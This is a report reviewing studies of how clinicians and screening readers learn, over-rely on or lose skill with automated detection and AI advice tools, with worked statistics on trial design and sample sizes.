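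A trial of bursts in screening would need to compare readers who received a burst with readers who received none, and with readers whose supervisors only asked them to recall slightly more women. The second comparison would show whether a burst does more than an instruction. Researchers could seed cases with known answers into the readers' normal work to measure how many cancers each group missed and how long any benefit lasted. Readers would also have to grade their suspicion of each case, so that the researchers could compare ROC curves as well as recall rates.

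## Training reviewers on the tool's own marks and mistakes

Reviewers who use the same tool every day could learn its typical errors as well as what real problems look like. Training them to do this also uses cases with known answers, but it shows them what the tool marked in each case and then whether the tool was right.

Such training could teach reviewers how often the tool is right or in which cases it is right. About 5% of the invented tool's flags are correct. A reviewer who learns only that figure will probably want more evidence before accepting any flag, and will then accept fewer false alarms but dismiss more correct flags. This raises the reviewer's threshold without improving discrimination, the ability to tell correct flags from false ones. A reviewer who learns that the tool often marks a certain harmless shadow can reject those marks and look harder at the others, which improves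 discrimination and could reduce both kinds of error.

### Case-by-case feedback on chest radiographs

In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012) tested whether feedback could teach readers to tell a program's correct marks from its false ones. In an earlier experiment by de Hoop and colleagues (2010), readers of chest radiographs had rejected 46 of 59 correct marks on lung tumours they had missed on their own. De Boo and colleagues suspected those readers had too little experience with the software to trust it.

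The readers were five residents with up to five years of training and one radiologist with more than 15 years' experience. Of the 140 radiographs, 56 showed a single lung nodule (a small rounded spot) that a CT scan had confirmed, and 84 showed none. The researchers divided the radiographs into four sets of 35, each with 14 nodules and a similar mix of easy and hard ones. Every reader took the sets in a different order, so that one difficult set would not affect everyone at the same stage of training.

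Readers first examined each radiograph without the software, rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that it showed a nodule, and recorded its location. They then saw the software's marks, up to five circles per image, and could change their rating. The software had circled 32 of the 56 nodules and 260 places without a nodule, so only about one circle in nine was correct. After each set, a researcher discussed every case with the reader, covering where the nodule was, which circles were right and how the reader had responded, so the feedback included the software's misses and false alarms as well as its correct marks.

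Readers dismissed as many correct marks in the last two sets as in the first two, 16 each time. The number of false alarms they accepted fell from ten to six, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. De Boo and colleagues concluded that short-term feedback does not help readers tell correct marks from false ones.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In each half, readers made 16 dismissals in about 96 opportunities, or 17%. Even if every response were independent, the margin of error on the change would be about ten percentage points either way, so feedback could have cut the dismissal rate to 7% without the researchers detecting it. Readers had also already received feedback on 35 cases when they began their second set, so the first half doesn't fully represent performance before feedback. If they learned quickly, the first half's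 results would already include part of the improvement.

The 17% figure also makes readers look more receptive than they were, since many of the correct marks fell on nodules they had already found. The researchers calculated that if readers could only add findings after seeing the circles, sensitivity would have risen from 65% to 69% in the first half and from 70% to 71% in the second. With 168 readings of nodules in each half, that is about seven more nodules found in the first half and two in the second. Combined with the 16 dismissals in each half, this suggests that when a correct mark fell on a nodule they had missed, readers accepted it roughly 7 times out of 23 in the first half and 2 out of 18 in the second. The doctors in Toda and colleagues' study accepted 67% of such marks. The estimates for the two halves come from rounded percentages, but they show no sign that feedback made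 readers more willing to accept correct marks.

Readers dismissed no marks on the most visible nodules. Of the 32 marks they dismissed, 25 were on nodules that the researchers had rated as having low or very low visibility. The software had circled only about two of the nine least visible nodules, and the six readers dismissed nine of the 12 marks they saw on these in total. That gave each reader too few examples in the whole course to learn how correct marks on the least visible nodules differ from false alarms.

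Readers also had little room to improve on false alarms, since they accepted only 16 in about 1,560 opportunities. A single resident with no earlier experience of such software may have accepted 10 of the 16. The paper labels these reader-by-reader counts as dismissed correct marks, but they add up to ten and six, which are its totals for accepted false alarms, so the label is probably wrong.

### Threshold and discrimination in the same study

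The readings without the software show a different change. Between the first and second halves, sensitivity rose from 65% to 70%, while specificity fell from 79% to 74%. The formulas for discrimination give:

First half: d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.21) = 0.385 + 0.806 = 1.19

Second half: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.26) = 0.524 + 0.643 = 1.17

Over the same period, c fell from 0.21 to 0.06. By these measures, readers had become more willing to report a nodule but no better at recognising one. Training on test sets without a tool had much the same result in Vietnam and in several of the American courses.

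The AUC, by contrast, rose from 0.76 to 0.82, although this change was not statistically significant. The AUC and d′ can differ because the AUC uses all five grades of the readers' ratings, while d′ is calculated from sensitivity and specificity, which count only ratings of 4 or 5 as positive. A reader who learned to give doubtful nodules a 3 instead of a 1 would raise the AUC without changing d′. The d′ values are also approximate because a hit required the correct location. A reader who was certain of a nodule but pointed to the wrong place scored a miss, while a confident call anywhere on a clear radiograph counted as a false alarm.

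Either measure describes how people read without the tool. If they had learned when to believe the circles, the circles should have helped them more in the second half. The software raised d′ by about 0.06 in the first half, to 1.25, and by about 0.10 in the second, to 1.26. It raised the AUC by 0.02 in both halves. Neither increase in d′ is large enough to matter, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

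Readers showed a faint sign of learning in how they used the absence of a circle. They could withdraw a finding after seeing the software's output, and comparing the two scoring methods shows roughly how often they did. In the first half, they withdrew about five correct findings and ten false ones, and in the second, about two correct and eight false. The change is consistent with readers learning from feedback on the tool's misses to keep nodules it had not marked, but it amounts to a few readings.

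### A day of training and a month of it

De Boo and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier studies in which training appeared to work. In one, *Computer-aided detection for CT colonography* (Taylor, Burling and colleagues, 2008), six radiologists received one day of training. Their sensitivity for polyps, growths on the bowel wall that radiologists look for in CT images, rose by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 24).

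An earlier conference abstract, *Reader Performance Using CT Colonography Computer-assisted Reader Software* (Taylor, Burling and colleagues, 2005), described the training. Radiologists with no training in CT colonography first read 120 cases, without feedback, using software that circled possible polyps. Two months later, they attended five short lectures and spent five hours at a workstation with two experts. After another week, they reread 20 of the cases without knowing where the cases came from or how many contained polyps.

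The 20 cases contained 55 polyps. The published detection rates for each polyp size imply that readers found about 25% of the polyps before the course and 44% after it, or about ten more per reader. The median number of false positives rose from 2.5 to 5.5 per reader. Finding ten more polyps is worth three more false positives, but every patient in the second reading had polyps, so the study does not show how often trained readers would call a healthy patient abnormal. The median reading time also rose, from 9.3 to 17.1 minutes per case.

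The training probably taught these radiologists more about polyps than about the software. They were new to the technique, and the course was a general introduction to it. They read only with the software, before and after the course, so it is unclear whether they would have improved as much without the software. Longer searching could also explain part of the gain. The software had circled about 36 of the 55 polyps (65%), so readers who reported 44% of the 55 after the course must still have failed to report at least a third of the circled polyps. Several of the researchers worked for or advised Medicsight, which made the software.

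The other study, *CAD-Aided Mammogram Training* (Luo, Qian and Romilly, 2005), lasted four weeks. De Boo and colleagues report that sensitivity, specificity and AUC all rose significantly, so of the three studies, this one gives the best reason to think that readers improved their discrimination. But De Boo and colleagues give no figures for the gains, and the study's title suggests that the software may have been used to help teach mammography. If so, readers could have become better at recognising cancer without learning when the software was wrong.

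| Task | Training | Sensitivity with the tool | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules on chest radiographs | Feedback after each of four sets of 35 cases | 66% → 70% | Specificity 80% → 77% |
| Polyps on CT colonography | One-day course | About 25% → 44% | False positives 2.5 → 5.5 per 20 patients, and much longer reading times |
| Cancers on mammograms | Four weeks | Rose significantly | None in specificity, which also rose |

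De Boo and colleagues suggest that people learn to use a tool faster when the problems are well defined, as polyps often are, than when they have to tell a faint shadow from the background. Their own readers' difficulty with faint nodules fits this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that beginners improve quickly at anything an expert teaches them for a day. The length of training alone does not explain the pattern, since a single day had a larger effect than feedback on four sets of cases. De Boo and colleagues also cite an estimate, untested at the time, that readers need about two years to learn to use detection software in mammography.

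Health Imaging's trade report *Utilization training improves CAD effectiveness* (2008) credits training with results that it may not have caused. It describes 12 Japanese mammogram readers who attended an instruction session on detection software and practised on cancer cases. They then read 100 examinations, first without the software and, after a 30-minute break, with it. Sensitivity rose from 89% to 90.4% and specificity fell from 76.1% to 74.4%, which leaves d′ almost unchanged, at 1.94 and 1.96. Because all 12 readers had received the instruction before both readings, the results do not show what it contributed. The Japanese researchers nevertheless concluded that all prospective users need training in both "the power and limitations" of such software.

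### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Trainers can explain a tool's limitations in a lecture or have reviewers encounter them in practice cases. Reviewers can learn from a lecture that the tool makes mistakes, and perhaps which kinds, but a lecture alone gives them no practice in recognising those mistakes. The wording of the instruction can matter, since only a strong warning reduced over-reliance in the experiment described earlier. Whether practice cases add anything to instruction is a separate question.

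*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) compared the two approaches outside medicine. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process while an automated system flagged faults and diagnosed their causes. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system failed to report, while the others were only told that this might happen.

Participants who had experienced the misses in training were less complacent about alarms afterwards and missed fewer faults that the system did not report (omission errors). But they were no less complacent about the system's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones just as often (commission errors). The training seems to have taught them about the type of failure they had experienced without reducing their trust in the system's diagnoses.

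If reviewers learn the same way, a course built around tool misses may help them find unflagged problems but won't make them better at rejecting false alarms, so a course for flag reviewers would need examples of both errors. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Its participants also had an advantage over mammogram readers. An operator who checks a process more often has a good chance of noticing a problem, but a radiologist who looks again at an unmarked mammogram may see the cancer and still think it harmless.

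The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and occurs among experts as well as beginners. Bahner and colleagues' training did not prevent automation bias, but it did reduce omission errors. Even a partial reduction in these errors could be worthwhile for a screening service if readers do not dismiss more correct flags as a result.

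Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected operators more than experience of it working reliably did. A few memorable failures in a training session might therefore outweigh many correct outputs and leave reviewers too sceptical of the tool.

Trainers can hardly avoid over-representing the tool's failures. In the invented set of 10,000 cases, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 unflagged cases to find one the tool missed, so any practical course has to select misses deliberately. If 10 of its 40 cases are misses, reviewers can see what kinds of problem the tool overlooks, but they will greatly overestimate how often it does so. Telling them the true rate might correct that impression, though Bahner and colleagues' participants reacted differently to information and to experience, so it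 might not.

### Physicians with AI-literacy training

General training in AI did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice in a recent trial in Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

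The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

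Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

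These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The effect may have been even larger among participants who read the recommendations, since those who didn't could not have been misled by them.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it cannot show how much the 20 hours of training helped, if at all. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the comparison was between right and wrong advice among trained physicians. Without the training, wrong advice might have lowered scores by 14 points, or by 30.

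No group in this trial worked without AI, so the difference probably reflects both automation bias and the help that the comparison group got from correct advice, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The unadjusted averages imply that physicians given the flawed advice scored about 62% on the three flawed cases, assuming again that the groups did equally well on the others. If they would also have scored 62% on those cases without AI, the wrong advice did no harm, and the difference reflects only the help that the other group received. Some harm is more likely, since the errors were deliberate and clinically significant.

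To test the training itself, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, give both groups correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, and report the results for the two kinds of case separately. Suppose that untrained physicians follow 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, while trained physicians follow 80% and 43%. Because d′ is about 1.0 for both groups, the fall from 60% to 43% would show that the course made physicians more sceptical of all advice, not that it helped them recognise errors. If 95 of every 100 recommendations were correct, the trained physicians would reject about one more wrong recommendation and nine or ten more correct ones than the untrained physicians.

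Another training exercise shows why the two kinds of case need separate results. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for 94. The students who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence from AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

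Every student had attended the lecture, so the average gain in that exercise reflects access to the chatbot. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a teacher-led discussion. That would be closer to case-review training, because students would learn which of their changes had been mistakes.

### A warning attached to each case

A system can point out the outputs most likely to be wrong, as an alternative to training people to detect a tool's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists at least ten hours of structured training as a requirement for taking part.

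The physicians evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green traffic-light signal. The researchers averaged the judgments of three language models from different families to produce this rating. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

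The benchmark figure showed physicians how far to trust ChatGPT in general, and the traffic light showed them which recommendations to doubt. The two always appeared together, so Qazi and colleagues cannot separate their effects. The traffic light is the likelier source of any improvement in discrimination, because a general accuracy figure does not help physicians find particular errors.

The traffic light helped by giving the physicians better information, and they may have learned nothing they could use without it. It also gave them a second automated output to rely on, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make them more confident in the error. The overall score does not show how often that happened. The finding more relevant to training is that physicians who had spent at least ten hours learning about language models still did better when the traffic light showed them where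 to look.

### Learning from outcomes that contradict the tool

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examined whether physicians correct misplaced trust in a tool once they see what happens to their cases. In two online experiments, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

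The AI labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug was therefore equally effective for patients with either label, and the researchers took the 50-point difference as the correct rating on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

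| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled as having low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

After seeing 60 outcomes, physicians still thought the drug worked better in patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive. Physicians in the second experiment also believed that a useless drug worked. Those in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI clearly affected how often they gave the drug.

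Vinas and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn from evidence. The physicians held wrong beliefs at the end, but nobody asked for their ratings at the start, so they may have begun with an even stronger belief in the labels and moved partway towards the truth. A comparison group that saw the same patients without labels would also have shown how much of the error came from the AI. This would have been particularly useful in the second experiment, where physicians gave a drug that did nothing a rating of 47 even for patients with discouraging labels.

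Following the labels also left physicians with less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 supposedly highly sensitive patients, so only three showed what happens without the drug. The average rating of 69.5 was close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, as if physicians had not allowed for those who would have recovered anyway. Of the other 30 patients, they treated about 17 and left 13 untreated, which gave them a much better comparison, and their average rating of 51 was almost exactly right. But a similar balance in the second experiment did not lead to the right answer, so a lack of untreated patients cannot fully explain the error.

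Vinas and colleagues' physicians had a harder task in one respect than De Boo and colleagues' readers, who learned in every case whether each circle was right. The physicians saw recoveries that depended partly on chance, so no single patient's outcome could prove a label wrong, and they had to work out for themselves that the labels made no difference. The instructions gave them no reason to suspect the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had already validated it. However, they learned every patient's outcome immediately, which rarely happens in a clinic.

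In flag review, readers' decisions similarly hide evidence. Accepted false alarms are discovered much sooner than missed cancers or dismissed correct flags, and they can only teach readers to be more sceptical of flags. A training set can correct this imbalance by including cases the tool missed and correct flags that readers tend to dismiss, with the true answer for each.

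## What changes during routine use, and how to measure it

Reviewers who use a tool every day get some training from it, even without a course. An alert can show them a mistake to avoid next time. But if they expect the tool to catch their mistakes, they may stop looking for them. A study in Kenyan clinics found signs of learning, and a study of colonoscopy in Poland found signs of lost skill.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

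*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions for errors during ordinary visits. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed the tool and employs the clinicians. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The software sends the patient's record to the model whenever the clinician moves out of one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a problem that threatens the patient's safety. Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert, but they have to acknowledge a red one before they continue. They can then change or keep their decision. Penda defined the colours in its instructions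 to the model, so that missing vital signs, for example, would trigger a red alert. Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because early versions raised too many red alerts.

At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see the alerts. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025, with 57 clinicians who saw alerts and 49 who did not. For those 49, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

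| Visits with a red result | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| At the first check in any category | 45% → 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| At the last check in any category | 35–40% → 20% | 35–40% → 40% |

If the last check of a visit is red, the clinician left a problem unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who saw alerts left visits in red almost as often as those who didn't, although Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them sound. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who saw alerts, and told each of them how their rate compared with their peers'. By the end, they left half as many visits in red as the other group.

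The evidence of learning comes from the first check, which happens before any alert in that category. Over time, clinicians who saw alerts triggered fewer of them, while the other group's rate stayed about the same, so a change in the patients or in the tool's criteria probably doesn't explain the drop. If these clinicians had started 35% of visits in red but resolved problems only as often as the other group, about 30% of their visits would have ended in red. On that rough estimate, avoiding problems in advance accounts for half of the final gap of 20 percentage points, and acting on alerts accounts for the rest.

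The alerts alone may not have caused this learning, since the same clinicians also received the coaching. They wrote longer notes, which leave fewer gaps for the model to flag even if their patients' care doesn't improve.

Independent ratings suggest that care did improve. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, rated a sample of visits. For visits after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in the group with alerts than in the group without. However, they rated the final record, so the only evidence that first decisions improved is the tool's own colours. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors, a larger reduction than in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model checks their notes,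 clinicians may learn to write what language models rate highly.

Clinicians also can't learn from alerts about mistakes that the tool misses. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that had ended with a green result for treatment. Some of these cases are debatable, because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, but a clinician who learns only to avoid red alerts could still make many mistakes.

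Clinicians also varied widely around these averages. At the tenth percentile, among the clinicians best at resolving alerts, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the share rose again towards the end of the coaching period, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had disengaged. A tenth of the group is only about six people, and the rate does not show whether they ignored the alerts or read them and disagreed.

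Nobody took the alerts away at the end, so the study cannot show whether clinicians would have kept their better habits without them.

### Colonoscopy without the tool

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used a tool performed without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks polyps on the live image. From then on, the date determined whether the program was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the program's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures, while doctors were getting used to the program. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

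The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

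Unlike sensitivity, this rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, so a change in patients could lower it without any loss of skill. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But in January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the open places to patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

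Chance may also explain part of the fall. The two centres with the highest starting rates dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. The other two fell less, from 21.7% to 20.9% and from 22.9% to 19.0%. A centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whatever tools it introduces.

With the program on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. This is surprising because programs of this kind raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. A change in patients could have lowered the rate both with and without the program, but doctors could also have lost skill that the program only partly replaced. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards loss of skill, and suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of such programs by comparing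 them with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. Data from centres that never used the program would have helped to separate these explanations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway with a different program. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using the program, while using it, and after stopping. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require waiting for tissue results.

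| Doctors and measure | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it, after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced, polyps of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but afterwards neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% overstates any lasting improvement, because the three with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between doctors, almost no improvement remains (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The inexperienced group had also gained about 17 months of ordinary experience since the first phase, which could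 have masked a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

The Norwegian study does not directly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the program. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without a program did not decline after one was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but three years of practice could have improved those doctors anyway. The evidence for a loss of skill therefore comes mainly from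 one before-and-after comparison, and the studies that found no loss could have missed a modest one.

### Why an average hides learning

Most trials of decision-support tools report one average for the whole period of use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use. An AI program did much of the searching and one person checked its work, so the count is approximate.

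Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes to people who see it for the first time. The habituation effect compares people who have used the tool all along with people seeing it for the first time, when both have it. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. A negative skilling effect means using the tool has made people worse at working alone.

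An average can hide changes over time. Suppose a tool raises detection by 10 percentage points on the first day, but reviewers gradually come to rely on it too much, and by the end of the month it lowers detection by 10 points. Its average effect for the month is close to zero, and a tool that confuses people at first and later helps them could have the same average. Within a single session, a reviewer who catches 40% of the cases the tool missed in the first half and 60% in the second averages 50%, and so does one who goes from 60% to 40%.

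Reporting the two halves separately would show the change but not its cause. The second half may contain easier cases, or readers may have become used to the test rather than the tool. To isolate the effect of repeated use, researchers need some readers to start using the tool only in the second half.

Showing the tool on a random selection of cases can also lead a trial to understate the tool's eventual benefit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually learn when to trust the tool. Suppose this learning would eventually raise their accuracy by 20 percentage points if they used the tool on every case. If a trial shows them the tool on only half of their cases, they get half the exposure and gain 10 points, so the trial understates the benefit by 10 points. The model is deliberately simple, but the problem could affect any trial in which the same people work both with and without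 the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times or lose it at different times. With five time periods, this makes ten schedules, so a trial would need at least ten people, and a useful one would need many more. The Kenyan study had only the first two groups, so it could follow the total effect over time but could not measure the skilling effect.

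### Testing whether training works

A test of case-review training needs a control group that judges as many cases with the tool, over the same period, without learning the answers. Otherwise, practice alone could explain any gain. De Boo and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no control group. People who work together may also pass on what they learn. One Kenyan clinician reported that the improvement in notes had spread to colleagues without alerts, which would make the alerts' effect look smaller than it was. Assigning whole clinics or reading units to training reduces this problem but requires more participants.

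The retest should use new cases, as in Geller and colleagues' trial. Half of each group should take the two sets in reverse order, so that lower scores on a harder set are not mistaken for a loss of skill.

Researchers should also report separate scores for tool misses, false alarms and correct flags. Suppose that after training, reviewers catch 60% of tool misses instead of 40%, but accept only 80% of correct flags instead of 90%. On a test with 20 tool misses and 20 correct flags, they would catch four more misses and accept two fewer correct flags, so the training seems to help. In the invented 10,000 cases, where the tool flags 54 problems and misses 6, they would catch about one more miss but reject about five more correct flags, leaving about four more problems undetected than before training.

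If the control group works without the tool, researchers need to run it silently on that group's cases, as Korom and colleagues did. Otherwise they cannot tell which problems the tool would have missed.

In ordinary work, researchers also have to follow up the cases that reviewers clear. Suppose two groups of reviewers each see cases that include 100 cancers, and one group finds 60 while the other finds 80. Without follow-up, nobody knows about the 40 and 20 they missed, so both groups seem to have found every cancer. The cases from both groups need equally long follow-up.

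Both groups should take another test several months later to show whether any gain lasts. Researchers should record any updates to the tool between the tests, because trained reviewers could lose their advantage if the tool no longer makes the mistakes they learned to recognise.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that readers catch 40% of the cancers that a tool misses, and a programme hopes that training will raise this to 60%. The usual formula for the number of readings needed in each group is:

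n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The value 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true rates are 40% and 60%. The calculation gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 94.1

Each group needs about 95 readings of cancers that the tool missed. If 6 in every 1,000 mammograms show a cancer and the tool misses one in ten, there are 0.6 such cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so each group would have to read about 160,000 mammograms. Reading both groups' mammograms would take about two fifths of a year's work at the 33 English centres described earlier, and the researchers would then have to wait for missed cancers to appear. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 50%, would take about 385 such readings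 per group, which means reading about 640,000 mammograms.

These figures also assume that the readings are independent. Ten readers who each judge the same ten missed cancers produce 100 readings, but if one of the cancers is practically invisible, all ten readers will probably miss it. Readings by the same person also tend to resemble each other. Even if every reading is of a different cancer, a modest correlation of 0.05 among each person's ten readings raises the number of readings needed from 95 to about 138.

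By the same formula, the Norwegian study would need about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, twice the 688 that Pedersen and colleagues planned for in each group of doctors. Their experienced doctors eventually performed more than 1,000 in each phase, which is enough to detect a six-point fall like the one in Poland, but too few to detect a fall half that size.

### Enriched sets and seeded cases

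Few screening programmes could run a trial with 320,000 mammograms, so most have to deliberately collect cases the tool missed. They can build a test set enriched with these cases, or mix cases with known answers into ordinary work.

With an enriched set that contains 20 tool misses among 200 cases, five readers can produce 100 readings of tool misses within a few days. But readers tend to call more cases positive in enriched sets than at work, so they may also catch more misses. They may also realise that the tool is unusually unreliable in the test and start to treat the absence of a flag as a warning. If trained and control readers react in the same way, researchers can still compare the two groups. But trained readers may have learned from the course how often such sets contain tool misses. They would then be warier than the control group in the test, but no warier at work.

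With seeding, readers work in their usual surroundings and do not know which cases are part of the test. Airports use the same idea in threat image projection, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Evans and colleagues' experiment in Boston showed that seeding is possible in mammography, though adding 100 cases took nine months.

The table shows how seeding would change ordinary work for the tool described above.

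| Added per 1,000 ordinary mammograms | Prevalence of cancer | Share of cancers the tool flags | Ordinary mammograms needed for 95 tool misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | 90% | About 160,000, counting natural misses |
| 2 tool misses | 0.8% | 68% | 47,500 |
| 5 tool misses | 1.1% | 49% | 19,000 |
| 2 tool misses and 18 flagged cancers | 2.5% | 90% | 47,500 |

Adding two tool misses per 1,000 mammograms hardly changes the prevalence of cancer, but the tool now misses about a third of the cancers that readers encounter. Readers who learn the answers will think the tool is much worse than it is. Adding 18 flagged cancers as well restores the tool's apparent sensitivity, but makes cancer four times as common among the mammograms. To collect misses faster, a programme has to raise either the prevalence or the tool's miss rate, because together they determine how often misses occur.

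Seeded cases are also a selected group, because a programme can only use cancers that the tool missed and someone eventually found. If human readers caught them at the original screen, the cancers were visible and may be easier to spot than most. If they appeared later as interval cancers, the earlier mammogram may show no sign of them. Experts therefore need to check that each seeded cancer is visible, and the results apply only to visible cancers. Readers could also recognise seeded cases if the images come from another machine or lack the usual earlier mammograms. Staff have to remove the seeded cases before the programme sends out any letters.

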